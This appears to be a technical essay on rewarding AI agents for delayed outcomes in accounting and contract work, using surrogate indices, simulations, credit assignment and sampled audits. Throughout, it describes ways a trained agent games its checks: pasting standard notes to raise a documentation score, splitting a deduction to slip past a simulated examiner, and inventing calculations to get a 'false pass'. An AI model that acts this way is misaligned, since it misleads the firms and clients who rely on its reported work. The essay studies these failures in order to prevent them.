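If the fitted relation is linear, the last step is multiplying the change in each measurement by its coefficient and adding the results. Suppose each unexplained difference left at a close adds $300 to the expected cost of later corrections, and each accrual without a stated basis adds $150. An agent that leaves two fewer differences per close but one more unsupported accrual changes the expected cost by −2 × 300 + 1 × 150 = −$450. These weights come from what the errors cost in the past, whereas in a rubric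 experts have to choose them.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California that had tracked people at four sites for nine years. They set aside the late outcomes for one site, Riverside, and the record of who had received training at the other three. They then used early results to predict the training's long-term effects at Riverside. Predictions from six quarters of data came close to the real effects, and the standard error for employment was 35% smaller than that of the estimate based on the actual nine-year outcomes. The result is encouraging, but early employment is a natural predictor of later employment, and the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results. They propose building a library of indices that have matched late outcomes in several studies, so that later users don't have to rely on one success.

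### What could go wrong in a tax or contracts practice

The method rests on three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among files with the same recorded features, the choice of policy does not depend on how the file would turn out. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition with those features added, P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, policy) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*). *Comparability* means that early signs relate to late outcomes in the same way in old and new files. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) adds an explicit requirement of *support*, which means that the index may be used only where old data exist.

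| Assumption | A violation in a tax practice | A violation in a contracts practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Managers give the agent the returns that look easy | Partners keep the difficult suppliers for themselves |
| Surrogacy | The agent's notes are complete, but it claims bolder deductions that no early measurement records | The agent flags the same clauses as a lawyer, but proposes weaker wording |
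| Comparability | The law changes, or the authority starts examining a different kind of return | The old contracts ran in years when few suppliers failed |
| Support | The agent attaches 60 pages of notes, which nobody did before | The agent proposes a change to every clause |

Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness, and a program can flag measurements outside the old range. Surrogacy is much harder to check because late outcomes are known only for the old files, which were handled without the agent. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy has no testable implications when the data are divided this way. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two forms of the requirement that the relation between early and late results stay the same, across all policies for surrogacy and across all sets of files for comparability.

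Another problem with tax is that the developer can fit the index only to returns that the authority examined, and the authority doesn't choose those at random. Because examinations are rare, even a large practice may have only a few dozen usable outcomes. Month-end closes are a better place to start because the next close and the year-end audit test far more of the work.

### When the early measure improves and the outcome worsens

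A surrogate can mispredict the direction of an effect, not just its size. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and it can occur even if the early measure does improve outcomes.

Suppose 300 of the firm's 1,000 old closes were for companies with complicated books. Accountants documented fewer of these closes, and auditors adjusted more of them. The firm then gives the agent a similar set of 1,000 closes. It documents every routine close but struggles with the complicated ones:

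| Close | Old number | Old adjustments | Rate | Agent's number | Agent's expected adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, documented | 400 | 4 | 1% | 700 | 7 |
| Routine, undocumented | 300 | 6 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Complicated, documented | 100 | 6 | 6% | 50 | 3 |
| Complicated, undocumented | 200 | 44 | 22% | 250 | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 1,000 | 65 |

The share of documented closes rises from 50% to 75%, but adjustments also rise, from 60 to 65. An index based on documentation alone would predict 750 × 2% + 250 × 10% = 40 adjustments. Complexity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the early measure and the late outcome. If the firm had recorded complexity, an index that included it would have correctly predicted 65. Many confounders, such as how careful an accountant is, never appear in a file.

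*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at streaming services. People with plenty of free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. A change to the service could greatly increase viewing among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduce it among people about to leave, so total viewing would rise while subscriptions fell.

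The paradox can also arise because the change does harm that the early measure misses. Facebook once switched off some of its feed's quality rules for a random group of users. Removing the rules against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, an agent that speeds through contract reviews might please clients until the first disputes arrive.

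### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

Statisticians have found ways to relax each assumption, but all of them need extra data or a substitute assumption.

Past randomized experiments can deal with hidden confounders. Suppose the firm once required a documentation template in half of its closes, chosen at random. The template raised the share of documented closes from 50% to 80% and lowered the adjustment rate from 6% to 5.7%. Documenting 30 more closes in every hundred therefore prevented 0.3 adjustments. That is one per hundred extra documented closes, whereas the simple comparison of old files implied eight. If an agent documented the half of closes that would otherwise go undocumented, with notes of the same quality, the firm should expect an adjustment rate of 5.5%, not the 2% that the simple comparison implies.

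This works because chance decided who used the template, so the accountants' carefulness could not have caused the difference. It also assumes that the template affected adjustments only through documentation. Bibaut and colleagues relax that assumption if other early measurements can stand in for the effect that bypasses the main early measurement. Their method needs many past experiments with known late outcomes. When each experiment is small, early and late results share some random error, and adding more experiments does not remove the resulting bias. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split each experiment's data and compare early results from one part with late results from another. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) presents a later version that does not require the relation between early and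 late results to be linear.

Few professional firms have such data. In the template example, the firm would need nearly 100,000 closes in each group to reliably detect a fall from 6% to 5.7%.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) replaces past experiments with two kinds of indirect evidence about the hidden confounder. If the confounder is how disorganized a client is, one kind might be the number of invoices that went missing the year before, which the agent can't have affected. The other might be the number of reminders staff sent during the close, which reflects the client's disorganization but doesn't itself cause errors in the accounts. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method's estimates were close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased.

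It still has to assume that the policy affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. The pasted notes violate that assumption, because the same level of documentation leads to a different result. Hung and Chen acknowledge that nobody can identify an effect that bypasses the early measurements when no file records both the new treatment and its late outcome, so more old files would not help.

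Another difficulty is that the ordinary index was designed for something that happens once, such as a training course. An agent usually stays in use, so one that closes the books in April will do so again in May. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the estimate into later periods by predicting each period's measurements from the previous period's. In two experiments on the messaging platform WeChat, each with over a million users, this reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasting methods. The method assumes that each period's measurements capture everything earlier periods did to later ones. That assumption would fail if April's measurements missed a plug entry that came to light only in the year-end audit.

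If some late outcomes are available for the new policy, a developer can check whether surrogacy is plausible. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) compares an estimate that assumes surrogacy with one that doesn't, then chooses one or blends the two according to their estimated error. In data from an HIV trial with 2,139 participants, the paper uses immune-cell counts at week 20 as a surrogate for counts at week 96. Assuming surrogacy cut the standard error from 9.21 to 3.87 but roughly halved the estimated benefit, so the more precise estimate was probably wrong.

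Their method is least reliable when the surrogacy assumption is moderately violated. In simulations of that situation, its confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow with 1,000 cases, but not with 20,000. Liu and colleagues also found that early measurements that predict only whether an outcome will be observed can make estimates less precise. For tax returns, this might apply to a feature that attracts examiners but is unrelated to errors.

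### How companies predict long-run effects

Online platforms have far more experience with this problem than accounting or law firms do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Its main example was using a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later.

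The usual practice is to run an experiment for three days to three months and extrapolate. The participants often found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome they cared about. They distrusted complicated indices, partly because nobody could explain to managers why an index had changed. Most thought effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

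These findings support using surrogates to choose between products. But agreement on whether to launch is easier to achieve than an accurate estimate, and two months is short compared with the life of a contract. The participants also admitted that systematic evidence on long-run effects is scarce. Companies tend to stop tests early when results are very good or very bad, so long-running tests are not typical.

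Reversals were more common when companies altered content quality, pushed hard for revenue in games, or changed prices. When Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more than the comparison group after a year, the opposite pattern to its clickbait result. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, a range of methods that learned surrogates from old records rather than from experiments often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

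Participants therefore preferred to learn surrogates from experiments when they could, but that requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, but many still have too few long ones. An accounting firm will probably have none, so it would have to start with old records and treat the result with caution.

### Comparing policies and training one

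One participant in the workshop gave an example of "metric gaming". A company finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on the seventh day rises, but it no longer predicts later activity as it did before, because the notifications are now producing it. A policy trained to increase an early sign automatically finds new ways to produce that sign, which breaks its relation to the late outcome in the same way.

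Suppose the accounting firm is choosing between two finished agents, neither trained on the index. One documents 50% of its closes and the other 70%, so the index predicts adjustment rates of 6% and 4.4%. Even if documentation is mostly a sign of careful work and does little to cause it, the second agent is likely to be better. The index overstates the benefit but may well rank the agents correctly.

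Now suppose the firm trains an agent on the index. In a group of four attempts with equally accurate figures, three have no notes and one has pasted notes. The three without notes each get a reward of 0.90, and the one with notes gets 0.98. The mean is 0.92, so the advantages are −0.02 and +0.06, and the update makes pasted notes more likely. By the end of training, every close has notes, and the index predicts a rate of 2% for all of them, whether the figures are good or bad, so the firm can no longer use it even to choose between agents.

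The original validation may have been sound, but it covered only the ways people had produced good documentation until then. Training favours whatever raises the measure, including methods that no accountant had reason to use. In Prentice's terms, each update creates a new treatment, and the firm has validated the surrogate only for the old ones. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) leaves treatments that change or adapt over time to future research. Refitting the index as outcomes arrive would eventually reveal the problem, but perhaps years after training had finished.

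*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) supports optimizing an index with a proof that, if the assumptions hold, the policy that does best on the index also does best on the late outcome. A weaker condition, that the index gets the sign of the effect right for each type of case, can be enough for choosing between two actions. But the proof requires the assumptions to hold for every policy the search might reach. That is much more plausible when a policy chooses from a short list of known actions, such as whether to give a client a second review, than when it can write anything in a file.

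Checking for support does not solve this. It would catch an agent that attached 60 pages of notes, but it would miss one that pasted in notes of normal length. Those early measurements fall within the same range as the old documented files, even though the agent reached them in a new way.

### Early measures that are harder to game

An early measure is safer in training if the easiest way to improve it is to do the work properly. As with automatic checks, records that outsiders produce are safer than anything the agent writes itself. Hiding the measure's formula from the agent helps little, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

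| Early measure | Who produces it | A way to improve it without better work | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes beside entries | The agent | Paste standard text | None |
| Risky clauses flagged | The agent | Flag every clause | None |
| Entries that match bank and supplier records | Outsiders, with a program to match them | Leave out entries that have no such record | Seconds |
| Corrections by an independent reviewer | The reviewer | Write a persuasive explanation for a wrong figure | Days |
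| Unplanned reversals at the next close | Whoever does the next close | Avoid making accruals | A month |
| The other side's questions about a clause | The supplier | Leave clauses that favour the supplier alone | Weeks |

Early measures that are closer to the late outcome are also less likely to miss effects on it. Correcting a wrong accrual a month after the close is nearly the same event as auditors later adjusting the close because of that accrual, whereas a note is only indirectly related to the adjustment. This is probably part of why platforms do well with the short-run version of their target. For accounts, the equivalent is using the cost of corrections in the first two months to predict the cost over the next two years.

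Contracts have no such convenient equivalent. Sigerson and colleagues found that short-run versions of a target can work poorly when the target is an infrequent, one-time event, such as a travel booking, and lawsuits are far rarer than bookings. A developer would have to use lesser events, such as a late delivery that the two sides interpret differently or a request to amend a clause. These happen more often, but they also depend on the supplier's conduct, so the index must include features such as the supplier's payment record and the type of goods.

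The measures that are hardest to game are mostly the slowest. Unless a developer simulates them, they are better for comparing a few finished policies on live work than for scoring attempts in training. Matches with outside records are the best candidate in the table for the reward, provided that a separate check catches missing entries. The number of notes should not be part of the reward, even if it predicted adjustments well in the past.

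## Simulating later consequences

A statistical index predicts the late outcome from signs that past work produced, so it can fail once an agent finds new ways to produce the same signs. The other way to shorten the wait is to take the books or the contract that the agent produced, simulate the following months in software, and base the reward on what happens. A developer can also simulate the months after each of eight attempts at the March accounts, even though the company can issue only one set.

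### Judging advice after seeing its results

People who rate advice as soon as they hear it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Suppose an agent reviewing a supplier contract tells the client that the liability cap is standard and carries little risk. The client feels reassured and rates the review highly. An accurate review would warn that the cap leaves most of the cost of a data breach uncovered, but it may get a lower rating because it makes the client expect trouble. Training on such ratings rewards the agent for reassuring clients, whether or not the reassurance is justified.

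Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had evaluators see a simulated result before judging. Their main experiment used a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of three products' features, but the customer could not. Each customer had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The feedback took three steps:

1. A simulated customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, talked to the chatbot and bought one of the products or nothing.
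2. The customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement.
3. The customer compared this service with that of a second store and chose the better one.

The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons, and others on comparisons that skipped the second step. They also calculated how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

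With immediate feedback, one small model reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' real score was −0.71. With simulated results, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but the real score rose to +0.18.

A language model gave all this training feedback, so the researchers also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, choosing questions from a menu and receiving answers generated in advance. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

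| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows the problem with judging at once. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they knew what they had bought.

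The method depends on keeping the simulated result independent of the agent's claims. If the chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the feature table doesn't change. In contract review, the simulator should work from the signed wording, not the agent's memo about it. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the real score was still +0.12.

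But a simulated result can reveal a mistake only if someone in the simulation discovers it. In one case, two dishwashers met the customer's requirement, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained on simulated results said that only the $950 model met it. The customer bought that model, learned that it was suitable, and never discovered the cheaper one. Likewise, an agent reviewing contracts could miss a bad clause without penalty if no simulated event tests that clause.

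### A simulated wholesale business

The shopping experiment involves one purchase with an immediate consequence. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a much longer simulation, SMB Bench, in which an agent buys stock for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the agent reads the sales records and suppliers' offers, places orders, and decides whether to cover shortages with emergency local purchases. It remembers only what it wrote in its notes.

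Mistakes show up late. Restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks, and when a shelf is empty, the records don't show how much more customers would have bought. Emergency purchases keep restaurants happy but cost about two and a half times the wholesale price, which leaves less cash for ordinary stock.

The simulator grades the agent once, on the change in the value of the business over the whole period. It deducts the value of stock that won't sell before it spoils, and expected future sales to customers the agent has let down. Without these deductions, an agent could look profitable by overstocking or neglecting customers in the last weeks.

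Bansal and colleagues simulated six businesses, each under three conditions. In the first, customers keep ordering as before. In the second, shortages drive customers away. The third adds a further problem to the second, as the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from Day 21. All three conditions look identical on the first morning. The researchers ran 16 models three times on each of the resulting 18 tasks and obtained 859 valid runs.

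They compared the models with a fixed buying rule, which orders enough from the cheapest supplier to cover expected sales until delivery, plus a day and a half. It keeps no notes and never adapts. Only three models earned more on average:

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program using expert wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
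| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest of the 16 models | −$8,667 |

Models often identified a problem without acting on it. A closer study of nine models covered 323 runs in which shortages drove customers away. In 69 of these runs, the agent wrote that its own shortages had caused the fall in orders, but it protected all its regular customers within the next three mornings in only 12 of those 69. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a sales forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. A rubric that credited correct diagnoses in the notes would have rewarded many agents that went on losing customers.

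### Why rewarding single decisions lowered profit

Simulating weeks of business for every attempt takes a lot of computation, so Bansal and colleagues first tried scoring one decision at a time. They trained a model to reorder onions and scored each morning's order by its estimated margin relative to the fixed rule. Training reliably raised this score, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other businesses. They don't report how much profit fell.

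They attribute it to three links between decisions that the onion score ignored:

- **Shared deliveries.** Suppliers charge extra for orders below a minimum weight, so the best onion order depends on what else is on the truck.
- **Stock age.** Today's order affects how much old stock the business must discount or throw away later in the week.
- **Cash.** Money spent on onions is no longer available for other stock or emergency purchases.

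Suppose an extra $400 of onions earns $60 more margin. If the business then lacks the cash to complete a restaurant's tomato order, and loses $90 a week because the restaurant orders less, the onion score still shows a gain of $60. In some early versions, aggressive ordering also filled the storerooms, and the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter.

### Restarting from a saved morning

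The replacement rewards the final profit but simulates only the last part of the quarter:

1. Choose a recorded run by a leading model and a morning between Day 60 and Day 85.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to that morning, which restores the same stock, cash, customers and notes.
3. Have the policy in training continue from there to the end, four separate times. Each *continuation* faces the same future random events as the recorded run.
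4. Give a continuation a reward of 1 if it finishes without an error and beats the recorded run's profit, and 0 otherwise.

In one group, the recorded run had lost $3,632 over the quarter:

| Continuation | Ordered in the first three days | Customer orders left unfilled | Emergency purchases | Profit for the quarter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,364 kg | 19.4 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | 1 |
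| 2 | 956 kg | 29.5 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | 1 |
| 3 | 667 kg | 109.7 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | 0 |
| 4 | 642 kg | 60.0 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | 0 |

Every row has the same history before Day 60, so the differences in profit come from what the policy did afterwards. The two continuations that ordered more stock at the start made more profit than the recorded run.

The training program computes each continuation's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing the result by that mean. Here the mean is 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Dividing by the mean gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one continuation had succeeded, it would have received +3 and the others −1 each. In 8 of the 16 groups, all four continuations earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

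The researchers also tried a simpler method, training an earlier model to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs on the training businesses. When it continued from 24 saved mornings, 17 attempts broke off because of errors and none beat the recorded profit. This may be because the public records leave out the private reasoning that had guided the original models.

### How a crash made mediocre runs look good

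Unlike a reward of 0 or 1, a reward measured in dollars of profit distinguishes a large improvement from a small one. Bansal and colleagues tried this with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. The difficulty came from runs that crashed because the agent sent a malformed command or exceeded its output limit. These runs received failure scores as low as −$65,000, a far larger loss than a business would normally make by trading.

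Suppose three continuations finish with mediocre results of −$20,000 each and a fourth crashes. In thousands of dollars, the average of the other runs, as seen from one of the three survivors, is

(−20 − 20 − 65) / 3 = −35.

Each survivor's advantage is −20 − (−35) = +15, so the update strongly reinforces all three mediocre runs only because they didn't crash. In the experiment, 26 survivors in such groups had an average advantage of +15.32, even though some of them earned over $3,000 less than the recorded run. Under the 0-or-1 reward, all four runs would get 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

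Some survivors had come close to the limit with very long outputs. Reinforcing them may explain why outputs grew longer and crashes more frequent. By the fourth update, the completion rate had fallen from 100% to 69% under dollar rewards. With the same starting mornings, it was 94% under the 0-or-1 reward. The two training recipes also calculated advantages differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using dollars.

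Under the 0-or-1 reward, a continuation that falls $94 short of the recorded profit, as the third one in the table did, scores the same as one that crashes. The standard also depends on the recorded run, so mediocre work can earn a 1 if the original agent did badly.

### The result on an unseen business

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with just four updates of 16 continuations each. They then gave the trained and untrained versions the same instructions and tested both on a business kept out of training. Each version ran 12 simulated quarters. The trained version lost an average of $4,495 and the untrained version $5,984, a difference of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133.

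The range within two standard errors of the average gain is about −$780 to +$3,760, so the data are compatible with no improvement or a small decline. One pair of quarters with the same condition and random seed accounts for $10,731 of the total difference of about $17,870. Without that pair, the average gain falls to about $650.

The results were no clearer on another business, which the researchers used to choose between versions. The trained version averaged $1,203 more, but only because one untrained run crashed and was scored −$25,000. Among completed quarters, the untrained version did better by $859. The untrained version won under the selection rule declared in advance, but the researchers tested both.

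The change in behaviour was larger. The untrained version switched off protection for its customers 5.8 times per quarter, and the trained version once. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three out of 12 to one. But the trained version still relied heavily on emergency purchases. It spent $11,868 on them per quarter, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190, and nearly 90% of its emergency spending came when ordinary suppliers had affordable offers. One likely cause is an instruction the researchers had added to keep stock low. Training also covered only Day 60 onwards, so the policy got no practice with decisions in the first two months.

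Better instructions probably helped more than training did. On the business used to choose between versions, they raised the untrained model's average profit from −$8,599 to +$1,216, partly by preventing crashes. A developer should therefore improve the instructions first, then measure what training adds.

### Giving credit to individual steps

A continuation can last 30 mornings and end with a single reward of 0 or 1, so if a bad order on the last morning leads to a 0, a good order on the first morning gets a 0 too. Extra rewards along the way can distinguish the good order from the bad one, but they can also change what the agent tries to achieve.

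Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form, known as *potential-based shaping*. The developer gives each state of the work a number, its potential Φ, which estimates how close the work is to success. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an added reward of

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less unless it equals 1. The agent gains reward when the work gets closer to success and loses it again when the work moves further away. Ng and colleagues proved that this added reward doesn't change which policy is best, however bad the developer's estimates are. Apart from simple rescaling, no other kind of added reward offers this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

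Take an agent doing a month-end close, with γ = 1:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciles the bank account | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Deletes a valid accrual | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Restores the accrual | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Submits the books | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The added rewards sum to zero, so only the final grade affects the total. If the agent instead earned a bonus of 0.3 for every accrual it recorded, it could collect the bonus repeatedly by deleting and restoring the same accrual. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can also favour longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus can change which attempts score best.

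The last row matters because the guarantee requires a potential of zero at the end of every attempt, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. The added rewards then have the same sum for all attempts that start from the same state, so a group method that compares only totals does not benefit from them. They help only if the training program gives each action more credit for the rewards that soon follow it.

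The guarantee also keeps the attempts' totals tied when every attempt fails. Some recent methods deliberately give up this guarantee. *Tev* (2026) lets failed attempts keep credit for their progress, but always scores a pass above a fail. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also keeps partial credit, rewarding each segment for how much it improves the match with a reference solution. Partial credit restores a signal for hard accounting tasks, though an agent may learn to collect progress credit instead of finishing. A close with a plug entry should lose its progress credit as well.

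*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) takes another approach, comparing segments of work only among attempts that reached the same milestone. This method would compare an agent's accruals only with those from other attempts that had also finished the bank reconciliation, so later mistakes would not affect the comparison.

A developer can also train a *critic*, a model that predicts from the work so far how an attempt will end. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary critics rank good actions above bad ones. They paused simulated household and shopping tasks, tried several next actions from the same point, and ran the task to the end several times after each action. Far from the end of a task, the critic ranked pairs of actions little better than chance. This is a serious weakness for work where early mistakes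 cause trouble much later.

Their own method, SCALE, also trains the critic to predict the probability of success, and credits each action with the change in that probability. If an agent opens a report on overdue invoices and the prediction rises from 50% to 65%, the action earns +0.15. If it then posts an unsupported provision and the prediction falls to 30%, that action earns −0.35. SCALE also credits earlier actions with part of the later changes, and gives the predictions less weight when they have been inaccurate.

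With a seven-billion-parameter model, SCALE had a success rate of 83.8% on the shopping test, compared with 79.7% for the best competitor, and 97.4% on the household test, compared with 94.5%. Both safeguards helped. On two tests of tool use, removing the accuracy weighting lowered scores by three to four points. Crediting only the immediate change did worse than giving no credit of this kind.

Hindsight methods look back from finished attempts instead of training a critic. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each step into a list of numbers, with similar lists for steps that have similar meanings. It then gives more credit to steps that resemble those in successful attempts. On seven question-answering tests that require searching, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged about 44%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 40.5% for a standard method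 with a critic. The extra calculations added less than 1% to the training time.

One version uses successful attempts collected before training, so the policy can learn even when every attempt in a group fails. This could suit a firm with an archive of approved closes. But resemblance to good work is another proxy, and an agent might learn only to make its files look like approved ones, as with the pasted notes.

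*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that most methods for assigning credit to individual steps redistribute a reward that comes from elsewhere. If the simulator grades the final books wrongly, assigning credit more accurately will only make the agent learn the wrong behavior faster.

### What a simulator cannot supply

The wholesale results come from one simulated trade, in which the researchers wrote the rules for how customers and suppliers react. None of the models ran a real business, and the results are not evidence about accounting or law. They demonstrate a training method and some of its faults, but a developer would have to test both again on professional work.

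Bansal and colleagues could fit customer demand to public retail data and check the workflow with real wholesalers, but in tax and contract work the hardest part to simulate is another person's judgement. An examiner chooses which returns to open and which deductions to question, and a judge decides what a clause means. There are so few examinations and court rulings that a developer has little data to simulate either person realistically.

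A language model can play either role, but the agent will then learn what satisfies that model. Suppose the simulated examiner questions only deductions above $10,000. An agent with a doubtful $15,000 deduction can split it into two entries of $7,500 and pass every simulated examination. A real examiner might take the split as a sign of concealment.

Simulators are more reliable when the consequences follow from records and arithmetic. For a month-end close, they can add later bills, bank statements and reversals to practice files that have known answers. For a contract, they can calculate what each side would pay if a given event occurred.

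Even then, the reward may depend on a guessed probability. Suppose a supplier's liability is capped at $60,000 and a data breach would cost the client $400,000. In one attempt, the agent accepts the cap. In another, it removes the cap for data breaches in return for a $1,500 price increase. Under the first contract, a breach would leave the client $340,000 out of pocket. If the chance of a breach is 1%, that is an expected loss of $3,400, and removing the cap is worthwhile. At 0.2%, the expected loss is $680 and accepting the cap is cheaper. Both comparisons also assume that a court would enforce the new wording and that the supplier could pay.

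The developer could run the simulation at both rates and reward a choice only if it comes out ahead at both. Neither choice does here, so the two attempts should score the same on this point. The agent should show the client both calculations and ask for a decision.

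## Auditing a sample of the agent's work

Automatic checks, rubrics, early measures and simulators can catch only the problems that somebody thought of beforehand. A policy in training may find others, and its reward will keep rising when it does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this in small neural networks trained with a check that accepted some wrong answers. The acceptance rate and the share of accepted wrong answers rose together, while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The training records could not reveal this decline because they don't distinguish correct answers from accepted wrong ones. A sampled audit can reveal it because the auditor examines the work itself.

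To use audits in training, a developer has to decide how many attempts to audit, which ones, what reward to give an attempt that fails, and who does the auditing.

### What audits cost

Each training run by Wang and colleagues used 307,200 attempts. Auditing 5% of that many attempts, at one hour each, would take one full-time expert over seven years (15,360 hours). An hour may be too short to audit a month-end close. The estimated times for completing the workpapers in FinancialAuditBench ranged from 2 to 12 hours, although reviewing a file is usually quicker than preparing one.

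Hiring more experts can cover the total amount of work, but the timing remains a problem. To finish 600 steps in four weeks, training has to start a new step every 67 minutes. Auditing five percent of a step's 512 attempts means checking about 26 of them, so 26 experts would have to be at work day and night, or training would have to stop and wait for them.

Human experts therefore usually train or test a cheaper auditor, which then audits the sample. This auditor might be a long-running program, or a language model that is more capable than the training grader and has more time and more records to work with. Testing it takes a manageable number of expert hours. Suppose experts spend 300 hours on 300 files and find serious faults in 100. If the auditor catches 80 of those 100, its detection rate is 80%, give or take about eight percentage points.

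Training an auditor from scratch takes far more labels. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, and measured what share of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the reference grade. That share was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Stronger models had labelled those comparisons. An accountant who needed an hour for each would take two and a half years to label even the smallest set. Most firms will do better to start with a capable general model and use their experts' time to find its mistakes.

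The experiments below all used automatic auditors too, so they provide evidence about how to allocate audits and set penalties, but not about how well human experts would audit the work.

### When a false pass stops paying

Suppose an agent can't work out a difficult accrual. It can submit a wrong figure that the automatic checks reject, which is an honest failure. Or it can invent a supporting calculation that gets the figure past the checks, which is a *false pass*. An honest failure earns 0.5 and a false pass earns 3.5. The developer audits a false pass with probability *p*, and one that fails its audit receives the penalty reward *c* instead. On average, a false pass then earns

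(1 − *p*) × 3.5 + *p* × *c*.

This is less than 0.5 only if *p* is greater than 3 / (3.5 − *c*):

| Reward after a failed audit (*c*) | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as an honest failure | Over 100%, so no audit rate is enough |
| −2.5 | Over 50% |
| −11.5 | Over 20% |
| −56.5 | Over 5% |

The first row shows that the most natural choice, correcting the score to what the attempt deserved, is not enough. The agent loses nothing by trying, and even auditing everything only makes the two options equal. If the developer audits 5% of the work, the penalty reward has to be below −56.5.

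This illustration assumes an auditor who never errs and an agent that compares average rewards, whereas training compares each attempt with the others in its group. If training simply subtracts the group's mean reward, the table still gives the point at which a false pass does worse than an honest failure at the same task. But whether the update makes false passes more likely also depends on the other attempts' rewards. At an audit probability of one third and a penalty reward of −2.5, a false pass earns 1.5 on average. Training reinforces it if the other attempts all failed honestly and earned 0.5, but discourages it if they all succeeded honestly and earned 3.5. False passes are therefore hardest to deter on tasks the agent can rarely do properly.

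Methods that also divide by the group's standard deviation, such as GRPO, change the arithmetic much more, because the division cancels most of a heavy penalty. Take one false pass among three honest failures. Its advantage is +1.73 if nobody audits it and −1.73 if an auditor catches it, and the second figure is the same for a penalty reward of −2.5 as for −56.5. With audits of 5%, the average is

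0.95 × 1.73 − 0.05 × 1.73 = +1.56,

so training strongly reinforces the false pass however severe the penalty. In this group, only an audit probability above one half would reverse that.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

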